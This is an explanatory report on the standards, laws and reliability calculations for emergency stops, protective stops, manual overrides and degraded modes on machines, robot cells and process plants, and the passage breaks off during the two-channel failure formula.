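# Engineering standards for manual override, emergency stop and degraded modes

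## What stops, overrides and degraded modes are, and who sets the rules

Engineers design automated equipment so that a person can stop it or take it over, and so that it can keep running with fewer functions when part of the automation fails. Factory machines have stop buttons, nuclear reactors have switches for manual shutdown, airline pilots can disconnect the autopilot, and the companies that run power grids prepare for the loss of their main control room. Laws and technical standards prescribe most of these provisions, sometimes down to how a button must latch.

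Manual overrides, emergency stops and degraded modes raise three questions. The first is what the rules require. The second is whether equipment owners keep these provisions in working order, given that years may pass before anyone needs them. The third is whether lawmakers could require the same of an operation where AI systems make the routine decisions. Such an operation may have no power supply to cut and nobody trained to take over. Answering these questions requires a few terms, which one machine is enough to introduce.

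### A conveyor and a robot arm

A conveyor carries boxes to a robot arm, which stacks them on a pallet. A fence with one gate surrounds the arm, a switch detects whether the gate is open, and a red button sits on a post beside the belt. This arrangement is ordinary. In its technical manual, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists conveyors among the equipment typically used with industrial robots.

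A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a belt and hits the button is using an emergency stop. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 13850), defines this as a function that a single human action starts and that is meant to avert or reduce a hazard. The stop takes precedence over every other function in every operating mode. It holds until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not set the belt moving again. ISO also asks for a design that lets people press the button without first thinking through the consequences. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether power goes off at once or only after a controlled slowdown (the "stop category").

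Later in the shift, somebody opens the gate to pick up a fallen label, and the gate switch makes the arm halt. This is a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers without a human decision. ISO's draft vocabulary for robotics (ISO, 2025) adds that a protective stop keeps the program's place so that restarting is easy, which makes sense for something that may happen many times a day. An emergency stop button helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and can reach the button, so ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an addition to the safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute. Microsoft's own rules, *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, require a protective stop and an independent emergency stop for every robot system. Both must also halt hazardous functions at the interface between robot cells and other areas.

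Suppose a box arrives crooked and the arm cannot grip it. The operator uses a hand-held control unit to steer the arm and straighten the box while the belt keeps running. This is a manual override, a human command that takes precedence over the automation while the equipment keeps running. The word "override" alone doesn't specify whether the person or the program takes precedence. In a note to its draft vocabulary, ISO describes a semi-autonomous mode in which both give commands at the same time and either can override the other, the person when steering, for example, or the program when avoiding a collision. An advertised manual override therefore tells a buyer little unless the manufacturer also lists the commands that the automation can still block. An emergency stop takes precedence over both the operator's commands and the program's.

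Suppose, finally, that the camera locating the boxes breaks down. The line could halt, but if the designer planned for the fault, the arm can keep working slowly, taking each box from a fixed position against a metal stop. In the draft vocabulary, "reduced speed" for a robot arm means no more than 250 millimetres per second. Working this way is a degraded mode, a defined way of operating with reduced functions or performance after a failure. "Defined" means that someone has worked out beforehand what the line may still do without its camera, and under what limits. A crew's improvised workaround is therefore not a degraded mode in this sense, even if it keeps the boxes moving.

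### What happens when the parts fail

A safety function is an action a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, such as halting the arm when the gate is open. ISO's practical test is whether a failure of the function can immediately increase the risk. The gate switch meets this test, but the counter that tallies finished pallets does not.

*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), the International Electrotechnical Commission's introduction to its general standard IEC 61508, explains that a safety function needs two separate specifications, one for what it does and one for how likely it must be to work. Its example is a rotating blade under a hinged cover that workers lift for cleaning. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within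 one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. IEC 61508 grades that dependability in four safety integrity levels.

The same reasoning applies to the gate in the fence. A buyer can go wrong by judging the switch alone, because the whole chain from switch through wiring and controller to brake has to be dependable, and an excellent switch does not make up for a worn brake.

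Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In IEC's example, a heat sensor that cuts the current to an electric motor before it overheats is functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though both protect against the same hazard. IEC gives priority to measures like the insulation, which remove or reduce a hazard through design, leaving stops and overrides to deal with the remaining risk.

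A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is acceptably low. Even a fairly simple machine can be unsafe when switched off. On the conveyor, for example, the arm may be holding a heavy box over a walkway, and if the gripper needs power, cutting all power drops the box. ISO acknowledges in a note that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep operating during an emergency stop.

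Equipment is fail-safe if its failures lead to the safe state, usually by removing power. The gate switch can work this way if current flows through it only while the gate is shut. Opening the gate then interrupts the current and stops the arm, and so does a cut cable or a loose terminal. The arm will occasionally stop unnecessarily, which a warehouse can tolerate. Fail-operational equipment, such as an airliner's flight controls, keeps an essential function running after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. One machine can need both kinds of design in different parts. The gripper over the walkway, for example, still has to hold its load if its vacuum pump fails, and a reserve tank or a second pump makes that possible.

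A faulty contact inside the emergency stop button is a latent failure. The line still runs normally, so the fault goes unnoticed until somebody tests the stop function or needs it, whereas a burnt-out belt motor is obvious within seconds. Fail-safe wiring catches many faults but misses some latent ones. For example, a contact that has welded shut gives the controller the same signal as a healthy closed one.

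Designers respond with redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do the same job. A second switch on the gate, with its own wiring, can halt the arm if the first has failed. Redundancy is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate channels. If both switches are the same model and sit side by side, water from the nightly cleaning may corrode both. Two controllers running the same software will share its defects. Diversity reduces this risk by using different equipment, software or physical principles, such as a mechanical switch paired with an optical sensor. One cause is then unlikely to disable both sensors, though they may still depend on the same brake.

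The IEC's list of sources of dangerous failures includes wrong specifications, omitted safety requirements, random and systematic hardware faults, software errors and common causes. Duplicating a part helps most against random hardware faults but does nothing about an omitted requirement. The IEC adds that programmable systems are usually so complex that nobody can, in practice, determine every way they might fail or test everything they might do, though it still considers testing essential.

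### Law, standard and check

A law sets a goal, a standard describes an accepted way of meeting it, and a regulator, a certifier or sometimes the manufacturer checks the result. In the European Union, for example, the law for machinery is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, applies from 20 January 2027.

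With some exceptions, the regulation requires manufacturers to fit emergency stop devices that halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The section on stopping does not specify how many seconds this may take. For machines that work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. This requirement sets a goal but leaves the builder of the conveyor line to decide whether the button beside the belt should also stop the arm.

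ISO 13850 is more specific. It calls the reach of an emergency stop button its "span of control", which by default is the whole machine. A designer may divide the line into several spans where, for instance, stopping everything linked would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Each span must then be clearly defined and identifiable, which gives builders and inspectors a definite requirement to check against.

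According to the European Commission, a harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) develops at the Commission's request. Its use is voluntary, and a manufacturer may use another technical solution to show that a product meets the law. But once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements that it covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, guidance from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warns that even a listed standard may not deal with every necessary aspect.

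The European edition of the 2025 robot standard (ISO, 2025) includes a table that matches each legal heading to clauses of the standard. For example, it lists three clauses for "Emergency stop" and four entries for "Failure of the power supply". The headings appear to be those of the outgoing directive. In the new regulation, the power supply heading also covers failure of a communication network connection, which suggests that such tables will need revision.

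Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves and affix the CE marking to declare that it conforms, so checking is less independent than many buyers probably assume. The European Union lists higher-risk categories in an annex to the regulation. For one group, an outside organisation called a notified body must always take part in the assessment. For another, the manufacturer may do without one only if it has followed harmonised standards, or official specifications that serve the same purpose, covering all the relevant requirements. A factory can also take on the manufacturer's duties without intending to. If it bolts a robot arm to a conveyor it already owns, and the change creates a new hazard that requires new guards and changes to the safety controls, the factory legally becomes the manufacturer.

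IEC writes standards, but it provides no mark of approval and accepts no responsibility for equipment that others declare to conform to them. A certificate for a safety function therefore comes from another organisation, and its value depends on what that organisation examined.

In the United States, OSHA's *Robotics* page says the agency has no standards specific to the robotics industry, so its general rules on machine guarding and on isolating energy during maintenance apply. Inspectors can also rely on the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. In a presentation on robot safety, OSHA listed citations under that clause alongside the case of a robot that completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. For technical detail, the agency's manual refers inspectors to industry standards, including the American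 adoption of the 2011 version of ISO's robot standard. OSHA's rules apply to the employer who runs the machine, whereas the European regulation applies mainly to whoever makes or sells it.

Standards also differ in scope. IEC presents IEC 61508 as a common approach for any electrical or programmable system that performs safety functions, and as a basis for more specialised standards. The European electrical standards body CENELEC (2007) lists versions for the process industry (IEC 61511), machinery (IEC 62061) and nuclear plants (IEC 61513). IEC 61508 is in its second edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.

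ISO 10218, by contrast, covers only industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics*, takes precedence over ISO's general machinery standards wherever they differ, though it relies on ISO 13850 for emergency stops and refers to part of IEC 61508. The first part treats the arm as an incomplete machine, and the second covers the finished installation, which in the example is the arm, gripper, boxes, program and conveyor together. The division matters because an arm that is harmless on a test bench may be dangerous beside a moving belt, and only the people who assemble the line can assess that danger.

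None of these machinery rules covers everything that runs automatically. The European Union regulates aircraft, ships, trains and cars under other laws, and exempts nuclear machinery where applying the regulation might undermine nuclear safety. Its basic definition of machinery also requires at least one moving part. A robot arm controlled by an AI system meets that requirement, but an AI system that approves loans or schedules deliveries from a data centre does not, so the duty to fit an emergency stop does not apply to it.

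## Emergency stops on machines and industrial robots

The duty to fit an emergency stop covers a conveyor and its robot arm. When a worker sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the belt and presses the red button, the stop command passes through a switch, a logic unit and a drive before the belt stops.

### From the button to the motor

An emergency stop button has a red head on a yellow background, large enough to hit with the palm. Bumpus and O'Donovan, safety engineers at the consultancy Occupli, put its height between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Behind the head is an electrical contact that stays closed while the line runs and opens when somebody presses the head. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 required "direct opening action", in which the moving head separates the contact through rigid parts without depending on a spring. The 2015 edition replaced that text, but Leuze, a maker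 of industrial sensors, still lists the requirement in its guidance. Direct opening action matters when a contact has welded shut, because a spring may be too weak to break the weld, while the force of a hand, passed on through rigid parts, can break it.

The head of an emergency stop button latches, so it stays down when the worker lets go. If it latched without opening the electrical contact, the button would look pressed while the machine kept running. The European Union's Machinery Regulation forbids any design that lets a person engage the device without triggering a stop command.

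The signal usually goes from the contact to a safety relay, a small unit with duplicated switches that checks itself for faults. Larger lines use a safety controller, a computer built to run safety functions. Many buttons have two contacts on separate wires so that the logic can detect when their signals differ, but someone has to set up that comparison. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a ready-made block of controller software for emergency stops. The block does not detect short circuits between the two wires, and the engineer has to add another block in front of it to compare the signals. A line built entirely from approved parts can therefore still lack a check that its owner assumes it has.

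Some machines need no logic unit. BG RCI's *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), guidance from the German accident insurer for the raw materials and chemical industries, accepts a simple circuit on used machines, in which a button is wired to a contactor (an electrically operated power switch). The contactor stays closed only while current flows through its coil, so the circuit is fail-safe, like the gate switch.

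The last part of an emergency stop system is whatever moves the machine. An electric drive may have a built-in function called "safe torque off", which removes the power the motor needs to produce torque. Another function, "safe stop 1", brakes the motor in a controlled way before removing that power. For hydraulic machines, BG RCI asks for valves that move into their blocking position by themselves, for example by spring force, and tells designers to check whether a clamp must keep its pressure. For pneumatic machines, it asks for a way to vent the cylinders, because rescuers may have to free someone trapped by the machine.

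Once the colleague is free, someone twists or pulls the button's head to release it and then gives a separate start command. The 2006 edition of the standard allowed a reset only where the stop was triggered, and each pressed button needed its own reset. For pull cords, which run along a conveyor and do the same job as a button, ISO recommended putting the reset where a person can see the whole cord. It also required instructions to inspect the machine along the cord's full length before resetting. These rules make it more likely that whoever restarts the line has looked at the place where the trouble was.

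A latched emergency stop button does not make a machine safe to repair. ISO warns in a note to the current edition that the emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, since anyone might release the button while a mechanic is still inside. A mechanic needs an isolating switch. The regulation requires manufacturers to make this switch lockable if reconnecting the power could endanger people. BG RCI advises against emergency stop buttons with a key release, partly because people misuse them as repair switches. A key left in the button can also injure the hand of anyone who hits it.

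### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the drives while slowing down | Power to the drives at standstill | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off | Yes |
| 1 | On, for controlled braking | Off | Yes |
| 2 | On, for controlled braking | On | No |

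A category 1 stop is often quicker than a category 0 stop. Category 0 cuts the power, so a heavy roller coasts until friction or a mechanical brake stops it, whereas category 1 can use the motor to slow the roller. The designer chooses between them in the risk assessment.

A category 2 stop is unsuitable for emergencies because the motor keeps its power while the control system holds the arm in position. If the control system develops a fault, the arm can move while a rescuer is reaching past it. Removing the power prevents a control fault from driving the arm, although gravity and stored pressure can still move it on some machines.

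Keeping the power on suits protective stops, which are frequent and need an easy restart. In Doosan Robotics' *安全等级停止功能*, a manual page on the safety-rated stops of the company's robot arms, the emergency stop can use safe torque off or safe stop 1, while the protective stop can also use safe stop 2, which leaves the drive powered. If a worker who opens the gate for a fallen label triggers a safe stop 2, the worker relies on the drive's standstill monitoring for protection.

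An emergency stop also differs from emergency switching off, which disconnects the electrical supply to protect people from shock. According to BG RCI, workplaces still confuse the two. Emergency switching off is less common. It is meant for equipment where only distance keeps people from touching live parts, and it must cut the power immediately. A category 1 stop would be the wrong response to an electric shock because it keeps the power on while the machine slows.

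### What ISO 13850 and the Machinery Regulation require

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to work with a single action, take priority over all other functions and meet a minimum level of dependability. BG RCI and Bumpus and O'Donovan both give that minimum as performance level c, and Bumpus and O'Donovan give SIL 1 as the equivalent. Performance levels, defined in ISO 13849-1, run from a to e and grade how unlikely a control system is to fail dangerously.

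BG RCI explains that a single channel built from well-tried components can meet the level c requirement, so not every machine needs two contacts and two sets of wires. The insurer recommends level d, with a structure that tolerates a single fault, where no available guard fully covers the danger and people often work close by. Its example is the pull cord on a profile-cutting machine. Manufacturers can exceed the minimum. Doosan Robotics, for example, rates the emergency stop input on its arms at SIL 3. BG RCI adds that the requirements for guards are often stricter than those for the emergency stop, which fits the stop's role as a backup.

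An emergency stop button's span of control must match what people can see and hear from that button. To show workers how far the span reaches, ISO prefers a pictogram, or just the button's location, over written text. Spans may overlap. Pressing one button must not create a hazard in any span or prevent the stop from working in another span.

The Machinery Regulation covers normal and operational stops as well as emergency stops. Every machine needs a normal stop, which brings it safely to a complete standstill and then cuts the energy to the drives. Each workstation needs its own control for stopping some or all functions, depending on the hazards, and stop commands take priority over start commands. If production requires a stop that leaves the energy on, the manufacturer may add an operational stop, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the standstill. These provisions closely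 match the IEC stop categories. When ISO matched ISO 13849-1 to the outgoing directive, it paired the normal stop with categories 0 and 1 and the operational stop with category 2.

Where necessary, the emergency stop must also trigger or permit safeguard movements, such as rollers moving apart to release a hand. The regulation's section on emergency stops follows the 2006 directive almost word for word.

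The European edition of ISO 13850 supports only the emergency stop provision, which is the only section listed in its annex on the outgoing directive. A manufacturer who fully follows the standard still has to show that the normal stop, the operating modes and the connections between machines meet the law.

The regulation exempts portable hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk requires. A guide to the outgoing directive, which BG RCI quotes, gives the example of a machine that might become unstable or break if it stopped faster than normal. The ordinary stop control must then be easy to find and reach, even for people who do not know the machine.

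An emergency stop can add risk in a chemical plant. Halting the pump that cools a reactor may cause a runaway reaction, and halting a stirrer can let unreacted material build up to a dangerous amount. BG RCI therefore considers it justifiable to leave emergency stops off chemical pumps, compressors, powered valves and stirrer motors in these plants. The operator must decide whether other measures are needed instead.

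### Why the button is only a backup

A short calculation shows why the regulation, like ISO 13850, accepts the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards. Suppose that the robot arm swings a part at 2 metres per second towards someone, and that a worker is standing within reach of the button. The worker needs 1 second to notice, decide and press, the control system needs another 0.1 seconds to respond, and the brakes then bring the arm evenly to rest in 0.5 seconds. The part keeps its full speed until the brakes act, and averages half that speed during braking:

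distance = (2 × 1) + (2 × 0.1) + (½ × 2 × 0.5) = 2.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.7 metres

The worker's reaction time accounts for about three quarters of the distance the part travels before stopping. Brakes twice as strong would shorten that distance by only 25 centimetres, and removing the control system's delay would shorten it by 20. If the worker needs another second to walk to the button, the part travels another 2 metres. The assumed reaction time of one second is optimistic for somebody who is busy with another task.

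A light curtain removes this delay. It consists of a row of light beams across an opening, and anyone who interrupts a beam triggers a protective stop. The builder calculates how far from the danger to place it, using a formula from ISO 13855. In the 2010 edition the formula was:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger zone, K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from when the beam is interrupted until the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before being detected. The 2024 edition keeps the product of speed and time but lists the added distances differently.

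For the same arm, T is 0.6 seconds, if the 0.1 seconds of control delay includes the curtain's own response. At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.96 metres in that time. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick needs a further allowance of 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres, so the builder must place it at least 1.09 metres from the danger zone. The part still travels 0.7 metres after the beam breaks, but it stops before the person can reach the danger zone. The formula includes no human reaction time because nobody has to notice anything for the arm to stop.

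The formula holds only if people approach no faster than K and the danger stays inside the zone. A light curtain does not protect against a part that flies out of the gripper. The emergency stop button is for cases like this, and for cases where the person is already inside the safeguards, such as a sleeve caught in a belt.

BG RCI is not quite consistent on this point. It first reserves the emergency stop for risks that are neither foreseeable nor reducible by safeguards, but then recommends one wherever certain critical situations are reasonably foreseeable, such as oil spraying from a leaking high-pressure hose or a colleague behaving dangerously. Its criteria also include machines that people can walk into and setting-up work with some guards disabled. Because these criteria apply to almost every machine, BG RCI sensibly concludes that almost every machine should have an emergency stop.

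### Working with the guard open

Workers setting up a robot often have to stand inside the fence while the arm moves, and faults and test runs can require this too. The gate switch would normally prevent it, but the Machinery Regulation allows such work through a mode selector, which must be lockable in each position. The selected mode overrides all other modes but not the emergency stop.

Any mode that permits work with a guard open or a protective device disabled must do four things at once:

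- disable all other modes
- permit hazardous functions only through controls that a person has to keep holding
- permit them only under reduced-risk conditions, without hazards from linked sequences
- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors

If a manufacturer cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that create a safe zone for the work. The operator must also be able to control the parts being worked on from the adjustment point.

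If the arm moves at only 250 millimetres per second and brakes at the same rate as before, the total stopping distance falls from 2.7 metres to about 28 centimetres. The arm travels 25 centimetres during the worker's one-second reaction, 2.5 centimetres during the control delay and less than 1 centimetre while braking. At that speed and distance, a person can often step back from the arm.

DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says machines usually run at limited speed or torque during such work, often moving only in short steps or only while the operator actuates an enabling switch. On robots, this switch is typically a grip with three positions. The arm can move only while the operator holds the grip in the middle position, and it stops if the operator lets go or squeezes harder. The third position exists because a frightened person may clench their hand instead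 of opening it. The arm also needs a separate command to start moving. In an emergency, the switch saves time because the operator's hand is already on it.

A technician inside the fence is also in danger if somebody outside starts the arm. Where a machine has several control positions, the regulation requires that using one prevents use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Robot engineers call this principle single point of control. While the technician has local control through a hand-held unit, neither the line's main computer nor a remote terminal may start the arm, but any stop button on the line can still stop it. The rule deliberately treats starts and stops differently because an unwanted start can kill the technician, while an unwanted stop usually only delays production.

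### The 2025 robot standard

ISO revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in 2025 after nearly eight years of work. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the main change was to make explicit the functional safety requirements that the 2011 edition had left implied. For example, if a speed limit for work inside the fence is only implied, a manufacturer and an inspector can interpret the requirement differently. Making the limit an explicit safety function means the manufacturer has to show how dependable it is.

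The new edition also adds requirements for operating modes and sorts robots into new classes, with functional safety requirements and test methods for each. It incorporates a separate technical specification on collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace, and older guidance on grippers and manual loading.

Its cybersecurity requirements are also new, though The Robot Report notes that they apply only as far as security affects robot safety. An intruder on the network cannot disable a button wired directly to a contactor. If the button instead signals a programmable safety controller, someone who alters the controller's software could leave the button looking and latching as normal but unable to stop the arm. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems on machinery in general to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where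 the circumstances and risks call for it. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

### Wireless and detachable stops

A wireless hand-held control unit lets an operator walk around the machine, but its stop button depends on a radio link. Under the regulation, a failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Designers usually meet this requirement by having the unit repeat a signal continuously, so that the machine stops when the signal disappears. Like a normally closed contact, this arrangement is fail-safe but causes unnecessary stops.

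BG RCI lists further conditions from IEC 60204-1. The machine itself must also have at least one emergency stop. Losing the connection, running out of battery or restarting the unit must not cancel a stop somebody has already triggered, and the machine may need additional reset controls of its own.

The emergency stop button on a unit that is switched off or unplugged looks as usable as any other, and a worker in a hurry may press it and lose time needed to stop the machine. ISO 13850 therefore requires measures to prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons. One option is a button that lights up red only when it works, which makes the light part of the safety system. IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from the German accident insurers' research institute, considers the two ways the light can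 mislead people. It may be on when the button doesn't work, so that someone presses it in vain, or off when the button works, so that someone passes it by.

European certifiers had described the second fault as a minor hazard. IFA accepts that ranking only for hand-held units, assuming the machine also has fixed buttons and the unit is mainly for the operator holding it. It wants the light on a fixed station to be monitored as dependably as the emergency stop itself works, because any passer-by may need the button. The light on a fixed station must be bright enough to recognise from up to 5 metres away, compared with 1 metre for a hand-held unit, and must last for 20 years of operation unless the plant monitors its brightness. If the monitoring detects a fault in the light, the machine must perform an emergency stop, even though the button may still work.

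## How the reliability of a stop is specified and calculated

An emergency stop on a machine must reach at least performance level c, or SIL 1. Each grade corresponds to a range for how often the stop may fail, so a designer has to estimate how often it will fail and compare the estimate with that range. IEC 61508 contains the general method. A chemical plant illustrates it better than a conveyor because a shutdown function there may not be needed for years.

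Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a vessel. If the pressure rises too far, a sensor signals a controller, which cuts the power to a valve in the feed line, and a spring closes the valve. An operator can also close it with a button. A cut cable closes the valve too, so the design is fail-safe in that respect. But the valve can stick open, and nobody will notice while the pressure stays normal.

### From the hazard to a SIL

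IEC arranges the work as a lifecycle that runs from the first concept to the dismantling of the plant. The hazard and risk analysis comes early. Say that the analysts expect the ordinary pressure control to fail once in ten years, that the vessel would burst each time if nothing intervened, and that the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 2,000 years. The required risk reduction is then:

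(1 ÷ 10) ÷ (1 ÷ 2,000) = 200

The protection may therefore fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. A demand is any time the function has to act.

The analysts then divide this 200-fold reduction among the available measures. A mechanical relief valve that works nine times in ten would supply a factor of 10 and leave a factor of 20 for the shutdown function, provided the two fail independently. Without a relief valve, the shutdown function has to supply the full factor of 200.

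The table converts these figures into SILs. The 61508 Association's workshop presentation *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the ranges for low demand. The ranges for high demand are in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics of software failure.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
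|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC does not accept a target failure measure below the SIL 4 range for a single system. It considers the lower limits of that range the best that fairly complex equipment, such as a programmable controller, can achieve at present.

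A target of 0.005 calls for SIL 2. The engineers specify the function (at what pressure it acts, which valve it closes and how fast), then design, build and install the system and validate it against the specification. IEC places the planning of validation and maintenance before the design work. That order makes sense because the interval between tests enters the reliability calculation, and a valve that nobody can test without halting production may need a bypass line from the start. Once the plant is running, the owner tests and repairs the system. If the owner later runs the compressor harder, demands may come more often than the assumed one in ten years, and the engineers have to return to the hazard analysis.

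IEC does not set a SIL for any particular function or prescribe a single method of determining one, so the required SIL depends largely on what the owner considers acceptable. An owner who tolerated a burst every 500 years would need a factor of only 50, and SIL 1 would be enough.

### Frequent demands and machinery

Workers may open the gate of a robot cell twenty times a shift. If the gate switch had a hidden fault, someone would open the gate and rely on the switch within the hour, long before a yearly test could reveal the fault. For functions like this, IEC uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the British safety regulator, classes a function as low demand if it is needed no more than once a year and, quoting the standard's first edition, no more than twice as often as it is tested.

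Machine builders can choose between two standards. IEC 62061, which IEC last amended in March 2026, keeps the SILs of IEC 61508. Its suggested method for assigning a SIL scores the severity of the injury, people's exposure to the hazard, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm. It assumes high demand, but a designer may treat a rarely needed function as high-demand if someone activates it at least once a year. Pressing an emergency stop button once a year as a test could meet this condition.

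The other standard, ISO 13849-1, uses performance levels instead of SILs. According to IEC 62061, the two standards use different methods but aim at the same risk reduction. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) describes how a designer determines a performance level. The designer first chooses one of five basic structures, called categories, which range from a single untested channel to two channels with thorough self-testing. A chart then gives the level from the category and three other inputs: the mean time to dangerous failure of the components, the share of faults that the self-tests detect, and the protection against common-cause failures. This simplified method is conservative in places so that people without much mathematics can use it. ISO published the underlying formulas in a separate technical report in 2026.

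### One channel

The calculation for the gas vessel needs only the rate of dangerous undetected failures, written λ. This rate excludes safe failures, such as a valve that closes without cause, and dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics report. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal the undetected failures so that someone can repair them.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, derive the formula in a few steps. If λ is constant, the probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). For values below about 0.1, this is very nearly λt. The probability therefore climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the interval between tests. The average height of that line is half its peak:

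average probability of failure on demand = λT ÷ 2

Take a rate of 2 per million hours for the whole chain of sensor, controller and valve. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give:

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088

That is in the SIL 2 range. With a test every five years, the same equipment has a figure of 0.044, which is in the SIL 1 range. Even the yearly figure misses the owner's target of 0.005, because the SIL 2 range guarantees a reduction factor of only 100. Testing every six months would lower the figure to 0.0044 and meet the target.

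Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret the average as the share of time the function is not working. On that interpretation, 0.0088 means that for about 77 hours a year the valve has an undetected fault that would stop it from closing.

HSE says the formula should be used only when the demand rate multiplied by the test interval is much less than one. Otherwise, a real emergency may well occur after a fault develops but before a test reveals it. With one demand in ten years, yearly tests give 0.1, which is low enough. Testing every five years gives 0.5, so the figure of 0.044 is less trustworthy than it looks.

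The failure rate is also uncertain. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, points out that engineers often take rates from handbooks and transfer them to new conditions by simple judgement. A constant rate also leaves out early failures and wear. This matters in a case Hauke and colleagues describe, where a hydraulic valve stays in one position for so long that fine dirt settles in the gap around its moving part and can jam it. They recommend switching such valves regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

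Owners can check the assumed failure rate against their own test results if they have enough equipment. In an example from Green and Bell, 750 similar devices produce 14 dangerous failures in ten years, or about 0.2 per million device-hours. A plant with one shutdown valve has no such evidence, because at about 2 failures per million hours, the rate assumed for the gas vessel, Lundteigen and Rausand expect a single component to go about 56 years before its first hidden failure.

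### Tests that miss some failures

The calculation so far assumes that every proof test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many applications. A complete test of the gas vessel would require raising the pressure to the danger point, which may itself be unsafe. Technicians usually simulate the signal instead, which can miss a blocked tube between the vessel and the sensor. Green and Bell also mention tests in which nobody checks that the valve closes fully.

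Proof-test coverage is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a test reveals. The 61508 Association estimates it for an example valve test that includes a timed closing stroke and a visual inspection but no leak test. The test misses internal leakage, which accounts for 15% of recorded failures, so its coverage is 85%.

Failures outside the test's coverage stay in the equipment until someone overhauls or replaces it. If C is the coverage and L the time until replacement, the average becomes:

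C × λT ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λL ÷ 2

Suppose that the yearly test on the gas vessel finds 70% of failures and that the equipment serves for ten years:

0.7 × 0.0088 + 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.032

The function drops from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 1 range, even though no test has been skipped. The 30% of failures that the test misses account for about four fifths of the total. Monthly tests of the same quality would reduce the figure only to about 0.027, so improving the test would help more.

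A partial test can still be useful. HSE calculates an illustrative case in which technicians can fully test a valve only when the plant shuts down, every four years. With these tests alone, the average probability of failure is 0.032. Also moving the valve part of the way every three months, while the plant runs, lowers the probability to 0.015. Doing this every hour would gain almost nothing more, because the failures that a partial stroke cannot reveal contribute 0.014 alone.

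### Two channels

Now suppose that the owner installs a second sensor, controller and valve, so that either chain can shut off the gas alone. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)² ÷ 3 over the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain the reasoning behind IEC's version. Either channel may fail first, so the first failure comes at a rate of 2λ. That channel stays out of action for T ÷ 2 on average, and the protection is lost only if the other fails during this time. Both then stay out of action for T ÷ 3 on average. Multiplying the terms gives the same result:

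2λ × (T ÷ 2) × λ × (T ÷ 3) = (λT)² ÷ 3

With yearly tests that find everything, this comes to about 0.0001, almost ninety times better than one channel. But common-cause failures are possible here too. The same dirt may clog both valves, for example. IEC's formula therefore includes a factor β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels at once. Leaving out repair times, the average is:

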